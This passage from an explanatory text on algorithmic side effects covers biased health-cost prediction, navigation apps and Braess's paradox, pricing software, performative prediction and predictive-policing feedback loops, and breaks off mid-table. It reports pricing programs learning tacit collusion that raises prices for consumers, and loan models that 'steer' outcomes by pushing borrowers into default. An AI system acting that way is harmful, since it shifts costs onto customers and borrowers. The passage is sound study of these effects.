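Regular updates can therefore prevent the later losses, but only if the designer knows the current level of every attribute, including the community's well-being, which was left out of the score because it is hard to measure. X changed its weights repeatedly in 2026, but reweighting likes and replies does not show whether a community is worse off. A penalty for side effects would have a similar problem, since designers would have to know which effects to penalise.

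Including every attribute in the score does not fully solve the problem either. The philosopher Sven Neth, whose *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful, has objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers too few kinds of proxy. A score might respond to everything a person cares about and still be too simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this objection by studying scores that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In an efficient state, no attribute can rise unless another falls. However badly people rate such a state, some score of this kind will lead a powerful optimiser to it. In the paper's restaurant example, the score rises with both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, yet the system maximises it by sacrificing satisfaction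 completely.

Cross and colleagues prove that such scores exist, but say they have not shown that designers are likely to end up with one. In the four-attribute feed, moderately wrong weights do little damage. If diversity and well-being count for half as much as they should, the system ends with a total value of about 19.0 out of 20. If they count for a tenth as much as they should, it ends with about 15.5, not far above the 14.1 it reaches when they are left out.

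### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Any of this is hard to check on a real feed because nobody has good figures for its users' well-being, but hospitals keep better records. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use software to predict who will need the most care. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

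Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used products. The product made forecasts from patterns it found in insurance claims, whereas Robodebt applied a rule that officials had written. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats these as different forms of automation with different dangers. The product's developers wanted to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

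A large academic hospital gave the researchers unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, and to patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

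The algorithm predicted costs accurately, in that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which can make it hard to get to a doctor even with insurance, and to discrimination and mistrust. An accurate forecast of cost therefore ranked Black patients below White patients who were no sicker, even though the developers had excluded race from the inputs.

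To estimate the size of the distortion, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the flagged group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Using the hospital's data, they also trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

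| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those flagged, and the flagged patients had more of the total illness. They accounted for less of the total cost, so the new model did worse by the old score. These results support a modest version of P3. The cost model's top 3% of patients had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, about three and a half times as many as a random 3% would have, but the model missed people whom a better target would have identified.

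The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were still planning to build such a change into a future version.

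Optum, the UnitedHealth company that sells the algorithm, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The company said that cost was only one of many things meant to guide the choice of patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The hospital's records give little support to this defence. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, they would have made up 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference.

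### Later work on the choice of target

The day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Other vendors began checking their products against the study's definition of bias. In 2020 the consulting firm Milliman tested two of its diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients and found no sign of racial bias.

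A later reanalysis, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, bears more directly on P3. In it, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) tested what happens when a model gets more information to predict the wrong target. They trained two models to predict cost, using records that Obermeyer's team had released in synthetic form to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they considered, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients.

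Extra inputs normally make a model better at predicting its target. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but it also reflects how easily a patient can get care, so a model that uses it will favour patients with good access over equally ill patients with worse access. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general condition for leaving an input out. An input does harm if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the real goal, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the goal only by random noise, extra inputs still help.

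Checking a target need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compares possible targets before anyone builds a full model. Using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records, the method identified which of two targets, cost or illness, was less biased. It worked because the records contained diagnoses as well as bills. A social media company that doubts whether clicks show what its users want has no comparable data to check them against unless it asks the users.

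## Costs that fall on people outside the system's goal

Predicting illness instead of cost corrected much of the bias in the health software. Measuring the user's goal more accurately would not help the residents of a street that a navigation app recommends as a short cut, because the app already gives drivers the quick route they want. P2, the premise that a system's outputs affect people and institutions in ways its score omits, can therefore hold even when the score measures exactly what the user wants.

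### Externalities and bad proxies

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Factory smoke is the textbook example of a cost, while vaccination brings a benefit because it also protects people the patient meets.

A bad proxy fails the person whose goal it stands for, while an externality affects somebody else. The test is whether the harm would remain if the operator could measure exactly what it wants. The health software would then rank patients by need, and most of the harm would disappear. The navigation app would pick the quickest route slightly more often, but the street would be as busy as before. Some systems have both faults. In the invented feed, engagement was a poor measure of what the reader wanted, and it also didn't account for effects on the café owner.

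Economists distinguish losses that work through prices from harms like smoke, which makes society poorer because nobody gains from breathing it. If a newcomer outbids a family for a flat, the family loses but the landlord gains, and in a competitive market such a loss does not by itself make society poorer. Advertising and rents both work through prices, so showing that the losses they cause are more than transfers requires a further argument.

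### The office water cooler

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, propose a procedure for finding externalities and building them into a score. One of their examples is a company that gives employees fixed times to use the water cooler, so that nobody wastes time queuing. If n₁ people have the first slot, n₂ the second and so on, and L is the cost of delay in each slot, the program minimises

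L₁(n₁) + L₂(n₂) + … + Lₖ(nₖ).

Each employee must have exactly one slot, and no slot can exceed its capacity.

Managers set this goal because they want less idle time. Nokhiz and colleagues look for people who are affected by the schedule but whose goals it doesn't take into account. Employees want to talk to one another, and customers want good service at a reasonable price. Strict time slots reduce the casual conversations in which colleagues share ideas and come to trust each other. Losing these conversations may lead to stress, resignations and poorer service. The schedule might also have the unplanned benefit of more privacy. Nokhiz and colleagues attribute the harm to ignorance, one of Merton's five causes, because the managers left employees out of the decision and overlooked what they valued.

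The proposed remedy adds a penalty for each pair of employees who have different slots and subtracts a benefit for each pair who share one. Suppose an office has four employees and four slots, and each person takes a minute to fill a cup. The following table compares three schedules, first valuing each pair's conversation at one minute of work and then at 15 seconds. The benefit of a conversation and the penalty for missing one are equal, and a lower total is better.

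| Schedule | Minutes of waiting | Total if a conversation is worth 1 minute | Total if it is worth 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Two pairs | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| All four together | 6 | 0 | 4.5 |

The original program would send everyone alone. The revised program brings all four people together if each conversation is valued at one minute, but returns to the original schedule if the value is 15 seconds. The effect of adding the missing term therefore depends largely on the value someone assigns to it, and an office of 100 people has 4,950 pairs that need values.

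The revised formula also covers less of the employees' interests than it first appears to. Nokhiz and colleagues count only interactions that contribute to productivity, so a friendship that cheers two people up without producing any ideas has no weight. Customers are on the list of people affected, but the formula has no term for them. The paper gives interactions a weight in the water cooler example, but for a hiring program it sets a limit instead. The program still picks the candidates with the highest scores, but the selection rate for each group must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The company doesn't have to decide how much weight to give fairness, but it still has to choose the groups and the threshold.

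### The provider's gain, society's gain and pushing back from outside

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, define the problem more generally. They distinguish between the value a provider gets from its system and the system's true benefit to people and their surroundings, which the provider can only estimate. Even a provider that cares about both will therefore choose different settings than it would if it knew the true benefit. They define the externality as the resulting loss of true benefit. Under certain assumptions, this loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the estimate when errors are small, so doubling the error makes the loss about four times as large.

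Small misjudgments therefore do fairly little harm. Leaving out a whole group is a large misjudgment, and a provider may not be able to notice it. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) point out in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, has no explicit way of getting feedback from people who are affected by its routes but do not use the app. They also object to treating such harms as accidents or poor design. A provider that profits by shifting harm onto others may know about B and ignore it.

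Kulynych and colleagues therefore propose that outsiders defend themselves with "protective optimization technologies", tools that change the system's inputs. People had already improvised similar defenses. Brasuell (2016), in *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods*, describes a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, who posted false reports of crashes and speed traps on his own street every rush hour to send drivers elsewhere. Uber drivers have switched off their apps together to create an apparent shortage and raise fares.

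The paper works out a more systematic defence for Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York City. Waze sent so many drivers through Leonia that the town briefly closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. A town can still slow its own streets with speed bumps, traffic lights or lower speed limits. In the model, Leonia takes four minutes to cross, so Waze starts diverting cars there when highway traffic slows to below about 31 miles an hour. If the town slows a carefully chosen set of streets by up to 25%, diversions start only below 26 miles an hour. Slowing them by up to 75% lowers the threshold to 19.

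As a result, the residents' own journeys take longer, and the diverted cars probably go through some other town. In a second example, which simulated a bank, volunteers took out and repaid ten well-chosen loans so that the credit-scoring model would learn from them. Nine fewer people in a disadvantaged group were wrongly refused, but the model also approved more people who would default, which moved the cost to the bank. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that in an arms race of such tools, the people with the most money and expertise would probably win.

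### Braess's paradox

Drivers can also delay one another, to the point where an extra road makes all of their trips longer. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described how this happens.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city every morning. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars using it, and continues on a wide road, which takes 45 minutes however many cars use it. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes. Everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

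The council then opens a link between the midpoints of the two routes, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones.

1. The first driver to try this takes about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes and saves 25.
2. Everyone else has the same incentive. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is less than 45.
3. All 4,000 drivers therefore use both narrow roads, and everyone's journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.
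4. Nobody can do better alone. A driver who went back to an old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

Drivers would all save 15 minutes if they agreed to ignore the link, but each of them would then gain by using it. The link does no harm while few people use it, as the next table shows for the case where the remaining drivers split evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers using the link | Their journey (minutes) | Everyone else's journey | Average |
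|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

When the first 500 drivers use the link, each saves 20 minutes and every other driver's trip takes 2.5 minutes longer, so the average trip time falls slightly. After that, each new user adds more time in total to other drivers' trips than she saves on her own. An app that recommended the link would be giving every driver correct advice no matter how many others were already using it, because the link is always part of the quickest route available.

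Traffic engineers call the final state, in which no driver can save time by switching routes, a Wardrop equilibrium. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) notes that this state is not necessarily the best one for the system as a whole. Drivers without apps may know too little to reach it. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) cites a study of cars with GPS in which only about a third of drivers chose the fastest available route. It also cites data suggesting that travel time matters more to people who use routing apps. If so, some roads used to avoid this problem because drivers kept to their usual routes or didn't know of faster ones.

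### What navigation apps do to real traffic

The best recent simulation finds a similar rise and fall. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, built models of Florence, Milan and Rome from the GPS records of private cars. They asked Google Maps, TomTom and other services for routes, then varied from 0% to 100% the share of drivers who followed them. The rest took the fastest route, with random errors added to imitate human judgment.

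In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first as more drivers followed the apps. In Rome, the benefit peaked when between 20% and 70% of drivers followed the advice, depending on the service. Emissions there eventually rose above the level without any app, by 9.1% with Bing Maps and 2.2% with Google Maps. In Milan, by contrast, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19–22% when everyone used them. TomTom's "eco" setting produced much the same pattern as the other services, although it takes fuel into account when planning each trip.

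At full adoption, cars also used up to 14% fewer road segments, and the share of emissions on highways and other major roads in Milan rose from 10% to 26%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the complaint about side streets, because Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates. The services therefore relied on typical traffic and never diverted drivers around a sudden jam.

*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) simulated 19 million trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, with cars able to change route when congestion built up. Even when every car could reroute, only about 2% did, and they saved 16 minutes on average. Total delay fell as cars moved off the highways, but some 7,000 kilometres of local road gained traffic. Three-quarters of that length gained fewer than six cars in the whole morning peak, while 110 kilometres became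 newly congested. The estimated gain to drivers is probably too high, because the comparison was with drivers who ignored congestion completely. The harm to residents was small almost everywhere and severe in a few places, which fits the stories about Leonia. Similarly, in October 2024, drivers following Google Maps around a highway queue jammed mountain villages in Italy, as Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues recount in *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*.

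Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City was more favourable. Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, estimated that the app saved its users 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions. These figures are averages for users in light pandemic traffic and don't measure the effects on people living along the routes.

The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment that Google later ran in ten large American cities. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe how Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments in each city whenever another route took a similar time. Google turned this change on and off from day to day for six months. The change altered the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by 0.35% across all the roads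 affected, including those that received the diverted cars. Ordinary routing had therefore been slowing other people down, and Google could undo part of that with almost no added travel time for its users. The improvement was small, and the published results cover speed and fuel, not noise or safety on the roads that gained traffic.

National statistics do not support the idea that satnav apps caused a large increase in traffic on London's side streets. Reid (2020), in *'Rat-running' increases on residential UK streets as experts blame satnav apps*, reported official figures in which traffic on London's quiet roads had doubled in about a decade. The Department for Transport's *Minor road traffic estimates review* (2022) later revised those figures. The old estimates had London's minor-road traffic growing from 6.6 to 10.4 billion vehicle miles between 2009 and 2019, while the new ones put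 it at 8.0 billion in both years. For Great Britain as a whole, the increase shrank from 26% to 10%. One cause of the error was that the 2019 sample of urban roads included more busy ones. The flat London total could still hide a shift in traffic from some streets to others.

Austrian politicians have acted on less exact evidence. The Tyrol region bans through traffic from leaving the motorway at many exits when the main routes are busy. Margreth Falkner (2026), a member of parliament, said that officials had turned back 1.1 million vehicles in little more than a year, and that a rescue team had needed a helicopter in one blocked village. Many of those drivers might have left the motorway even without an app. In March 2026 the lower house passed a law that requires navigation providers to display such bans and follow them when planning routes, and penalises those that do not.

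### Job advertisements that reached fewer women

In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker tested a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. They set it to reach both men and women, but Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women did not explain the gap. The share of women who worked in each country did not explain it either.

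Lambrecht and Tucker traced the careers ad's skew towards men to the price of advertising. Advertisers compete in an auction for each view, and sellers of consumer goods pay more to reach women, especially younger women, because they make many household purchases. If a thousand views cost 6 dollars for women and 5 dollars for men, a system designed to get the most views for the money will tend to show the ad to men. Nobody intended to keep women out of engineering, since the shops were trying to reach customers and the careers campaign was trying to reach an audience.

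This loss arises through prices, but it is more than a transfer between bidders. A woman who would have valued hearing about the career cannot bid for her own attention, so the auction does not account for what she misses. The obvious remedy, a separate campaign for women, conflicts with rules against discrimination. Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop American employers from targeting job advertisements by sex.

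Price only partly explains skewed advertising. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook with the same target audience and budget. The advertisements for timber work reached an audience about 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one about 85% female. The difference seems to have come mostly from the system's predictions about who would respond.

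### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Owners usually score a pricing program by their profit, which they can measure very well. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists tested how such programs behave when they compete. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, records the rewards and gradually favours those with the highest rewards. Each program received the prices from the previous round. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

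With two sellers, the programs typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over normal competition. To find out why, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and both returned to the old level over the next several rounds. The short price war made the initial cut unprofitable, which is also how human cartels deter their members from cutting prices. The effect weakened with more sellers, but four sellers still earned 56% of the extra profit.

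Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a simple and stable market, with every seller using the same kind of program. Real markets are messier, so field evidence matters more. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut each other, though the researchers could not examine the software.

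Drivers who pay more for petrol are customers, so economists would normally attribute their loss to market power, not to an externality. But the drivers had no part in the decision to use the software. Unlike the family outbid for a flat, they also face a price that competition has failed to hold down. That price deters some people who would have paid more than it cost to supply the petrol.

American competition law has trouble with this kind of learning because its main rule against price-fixing requires an agreement. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states brought a different kind of case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases, and that the company used it to recommend prices to all of them. White House economists estimated that December that such software was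 costing tenants in the affected buildings an average of 70 dollars a month. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that landlords who adopted such software raised rents faster when the market was strong but also cut them faster when it was weak.

In November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in which the company admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. Greystar, the largest American apartment manager, had already settled with the department in August. By that autumn, landlords had agreed to pay more than 141 million dollars to settle tenants' claims, and New York had banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them. Courts have been more lenient when pricing software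 does not combine competitors' confidential data. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program, ruling that the licensing did not in itself restrain competition.

### Whether algorithms add anything to ordinary side effects

Every market activity has side effects. A new bakery brings delivery vans to its street and may put an older bakery out of business. Taxi drivers knew the back streets long before Waze, and petrol station owners could always read the price on a competitor's sign across the road. If P2 means only that other people are affected, it is true of almost everything anyone does and gives no particular reason to worry about algorithms.

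Scale makes some difference. A short cut that only locals know stays fairly quiet, but an app shows it to strangers too, and in the Bay Area model only 2% of trips were enough to create 110 kilometres of new congestion. Speed also matters. A seller gains from cutting a price because customers arrive before competitors react, and a competitor's program that reacts within minutes removes much of that gain. Alexander MacKay and Zach Brown found a related effect among online sellers of allergy medicine. The sellers that could change prices fastest consistently undercut slower rivals, who then had less reason to start a price war they could not win. In MacKay and Brown's model, prices ended up higher even without collusion.

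The most important source of these costs may be that many people use the same software. When thousands of drivers choose their own routes, their different habits and mistakes spread them across many roads, but a navigation service tends to give the same route to everyone making the same trip. Landlords who set rents separately sometimes misjudge the market and undercut one another, but shared pricing software prevents many of those mistakes. Similar problems can arise when many employers or lenders rely on one algorithm.

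The same concentration makes some of the harm easier to correct. Google changed its software to steer drivers away from the same 100 stretches of road on alternate days, which nobody could have persuaded thousands of taxi drivers to do. But the experiment offered drivers only alternatives that took a similar time. An app that added ten minutes to a journey to keep traffic out of a village would probably lose users to one that did not, so Austria has a reason to impose its rule on every provider at once.

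## Predictions that change what they predict

A navigation app that recommends an empty road to thousands of drivers can fill the road and make its own forecast wrong. Other forecasts help make themselves come true. If a bank's algorithm predicts that a borrower is likely to default and the bank charges her more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. In both cases the algorithm only looks for patterns in past data, but people act on its output, and their actions change the data it learns from next. This creates a feedback loop.

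Merton described public forecasts that alter their own outcomes, and the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting impossible. Herbert Simon and two other economists answered this argument in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. Their answer was that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after everyone has heard it. A forecast that comes true this way is not necessarily a good one to publish, since a bank's gloomy prediction may come true only because the bank acted on it.

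### Stable models and optimal models

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, dropped this assumption. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people act on its predictions. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a single case z, its performative risk is its average error on the data it causes:

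PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ).

A model is stable if no other model would make smaller errors on the data that this one causes. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that it would itself cause.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose half of a lender's customers are new businesses and half are established ones. If forecasts had no effect, 70% of the new businesses and 30% of the established ones would default. But the lender charges higher interest when it forecasts more defaults, so every 10 percentage points a forecast is above 50% adds 2 points to the default rate, and every 10 points below 50% subtracts 2. The table shows the results for new businesses. The results for established businesses are the mirror image.

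| Lender's model | Forecast default rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecast is exactly right, so the lender finds no reason in its records to change the model, even though the model caused some of the defaults. The optimal model overstates the risk but has the smallest error, because it pushes more new businesses into default and fewer established ones, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" here means best for the lender's score, which doesn't include the harm of a bankruptcy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning. Rewarding a system for steering gives it an incentive to change its users.

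Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. If the lender retrains its original model on each new set of results, its forecast goes from 70% to 74%, 74.8% and 74.96%, closing in on the stable forecast of 75%. In symbols, each new model θₜ₊₁ is the one that minimises average error on data from D(θₜ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

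ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes as the data or the settings change. If the data do not react too strongly to the model, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If the error also never changes abruptly with the data, the stable model is close to the optimal one.

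When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who all take the back road that an app predicts will be fastest. If they take it whenever the app puts the chance of a jam there below 50%, and avoid it otherwise, a low forecast causes a jam and a high one prevents it. A retrained model would then switch between 0% and 100% forever and be wrong every time. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges in a wider range of cases when it uses data from several earlier rounds, not just the latest.

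Even when retraining settles, an operator can easily check that a model is stable but cannot tell from the same data whether another model would have led to better results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. Predictions can also change outcomes for the better. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them and, they hope, prove the forecast wrong.

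### Patrols that follow their own records

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that decides where to send police. Their simplest model has two districts. Officers patrol each in proportion to its recorded crimes, and only crimes they find on patrol are added to the record.

Suppose Northside and Southside have the same amount of crime, but the police start with 60 recorded crimes in Northside and 40 in Southside. They send out 100 patrols a week, and one patrol in ten finds a crime.

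1. In the first week, 60 patrols go to Northside and find 6 crimes, while 40 go to Southside and find 4.
2. The totals are now 66 and 44, so Northside still has 60% of the records.
3. In the second week it again gets 60 patrols, which again find 6 crimes.

The imbalance never corrects itself, and each week's records seem to confirm it. Chance adds a further distortion. Ensign and colleagues model the process as drawing balls from an urn, where each colour represents a district, and adding another ball of the same colour whenever a patrol finds a crime. The split between districts eventually settles at a random value, and the starting records affect which values are likely. If each district starts with a single record, every final split is equally likely.

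If the districts' crime rates differ even slightly, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. With rates of 10% and 11%, the district at 11% ends up with all the patrols, although its fair share would be about 52%. But if each district started with ten records and both totals grew at their average rates, the police would have to record hundreds of billions of crimes before 90% of patrols went to one district. A larger gap takes effect sooner. In a simulation that used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and gradually dropped old records, all the patrols converged on the busier of two districts within 1,000 days, although its fair share was 56.7%.

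The correction is to update the model with only some of the crimes that patrols find. If a district gets 60% of the patrols, the police leave out 60% of the crimes found there. In the invented example, they would keep an average of 2.4 of Northside's 6 crimes and 2.4 of Southside's 4, so both districts would add records at the same rate.

| Start of week | Northside's patrols, uncorrected | Northside's patrols, corrected |
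|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 59.5% |
| 11 | 60% | 56.7% |
| 53 | 60% | 52.8% |

Residents' crime reports also weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight in the 10% and 11% example, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the busier district 53.6% of patrols, close to its fair share. This result assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation of Bogotá in which software that learned from victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims often did not report crimes.

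### Evidence from police departments

The best-known product came from PredPol, an American company later renamed Geolitica. Its software adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk in the same place. Police officers are only in some places, however, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a critic who explains that the method suits earthquakes better because "you have seismographs everywhere".

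Much of the evidence for runaway loops comes from simulations. The most influential, a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, applied a published version of PredPol's algorithm to Oakland's drug records. The Markup (2021) noted that the study did not examine any predictions the company had delivered to police. In practice, PredPol's software mostly used data on crimes such as burglary and car theft, which are less prone to the loop than drug offences because victims usually report them.

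*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports on the main field experiment, which took place in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013. Officers in three divisions received a daily map of 20 small target areas. An algorithm chose the areas on randomly selected days and a human analyst chose them on the others, and the officers did not know which had done so. The racial mix of arrests was about the same on both kinds of day. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the areas, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime did not rise.

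The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias?* (2020) notes that Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because both kinds of day added to the same division's records and any distortion that built up over time would have affected both. It could not show whether the analysts' own choices were fair.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measures what happened when officers received a prediction. In November 2019 a large American jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes its PredPol software used, which changed the target areas on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old areas without showing them, so Jabri could compare places with similar predicted risk that did and did not appear on the map. Serious crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. Racial disparities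 in arrests grew, partly because arrests of white people for serious violence fell. There were also signs of more traffic arrests of Black people.

These results suggest that the type of crime determines whether a forecast confirms or undermines itself. If patrols deter burglary, a burglary forecast reduces recorded burglaries and so partly undermines itself. A forecast of traffic offences would confirm itself if patrols lead to more traffic stops, but PredPol did not use traffic offences in this jurisdiction, so the extra stops would not have affected its predictions.

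A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the predictions. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officials said they never used the software to direct patrols. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions there matched a crime that someone later reported. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. These differences could result from biased records or real differences in crime, with or without a feedback loop.

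Many of the best-known programmes have ended. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reviews several that tried to predict who would be involved in violence. Chicago's "heat list" scored residents on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. People on an early version of the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot, and the city dropped the programme in 2019. Los Angeles closed a similar programme that year. It stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and its police chief cited the cost, BuzzFeed News reported. Santa Cruz, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing the same year. In 2023 The Markup reported that Geolitica, as PredPol was by then called, would close at the end of the year. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that profile people to predict whether they will commit a crime.

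The practice continues in other forms. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed system. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page relayed a report that US Border Patrol units were analysing people's financial records to choose drivers for local police to stop.

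### When many employers use one model

A single police force creates its own feedback loop, but other problems arise when many organisations rely on the same model. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can hire worse employees when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would have used alone.

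Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. A program ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. Each firm's own recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, but the two recruiters err independently. Each firm is equally likely to choose first. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the program |
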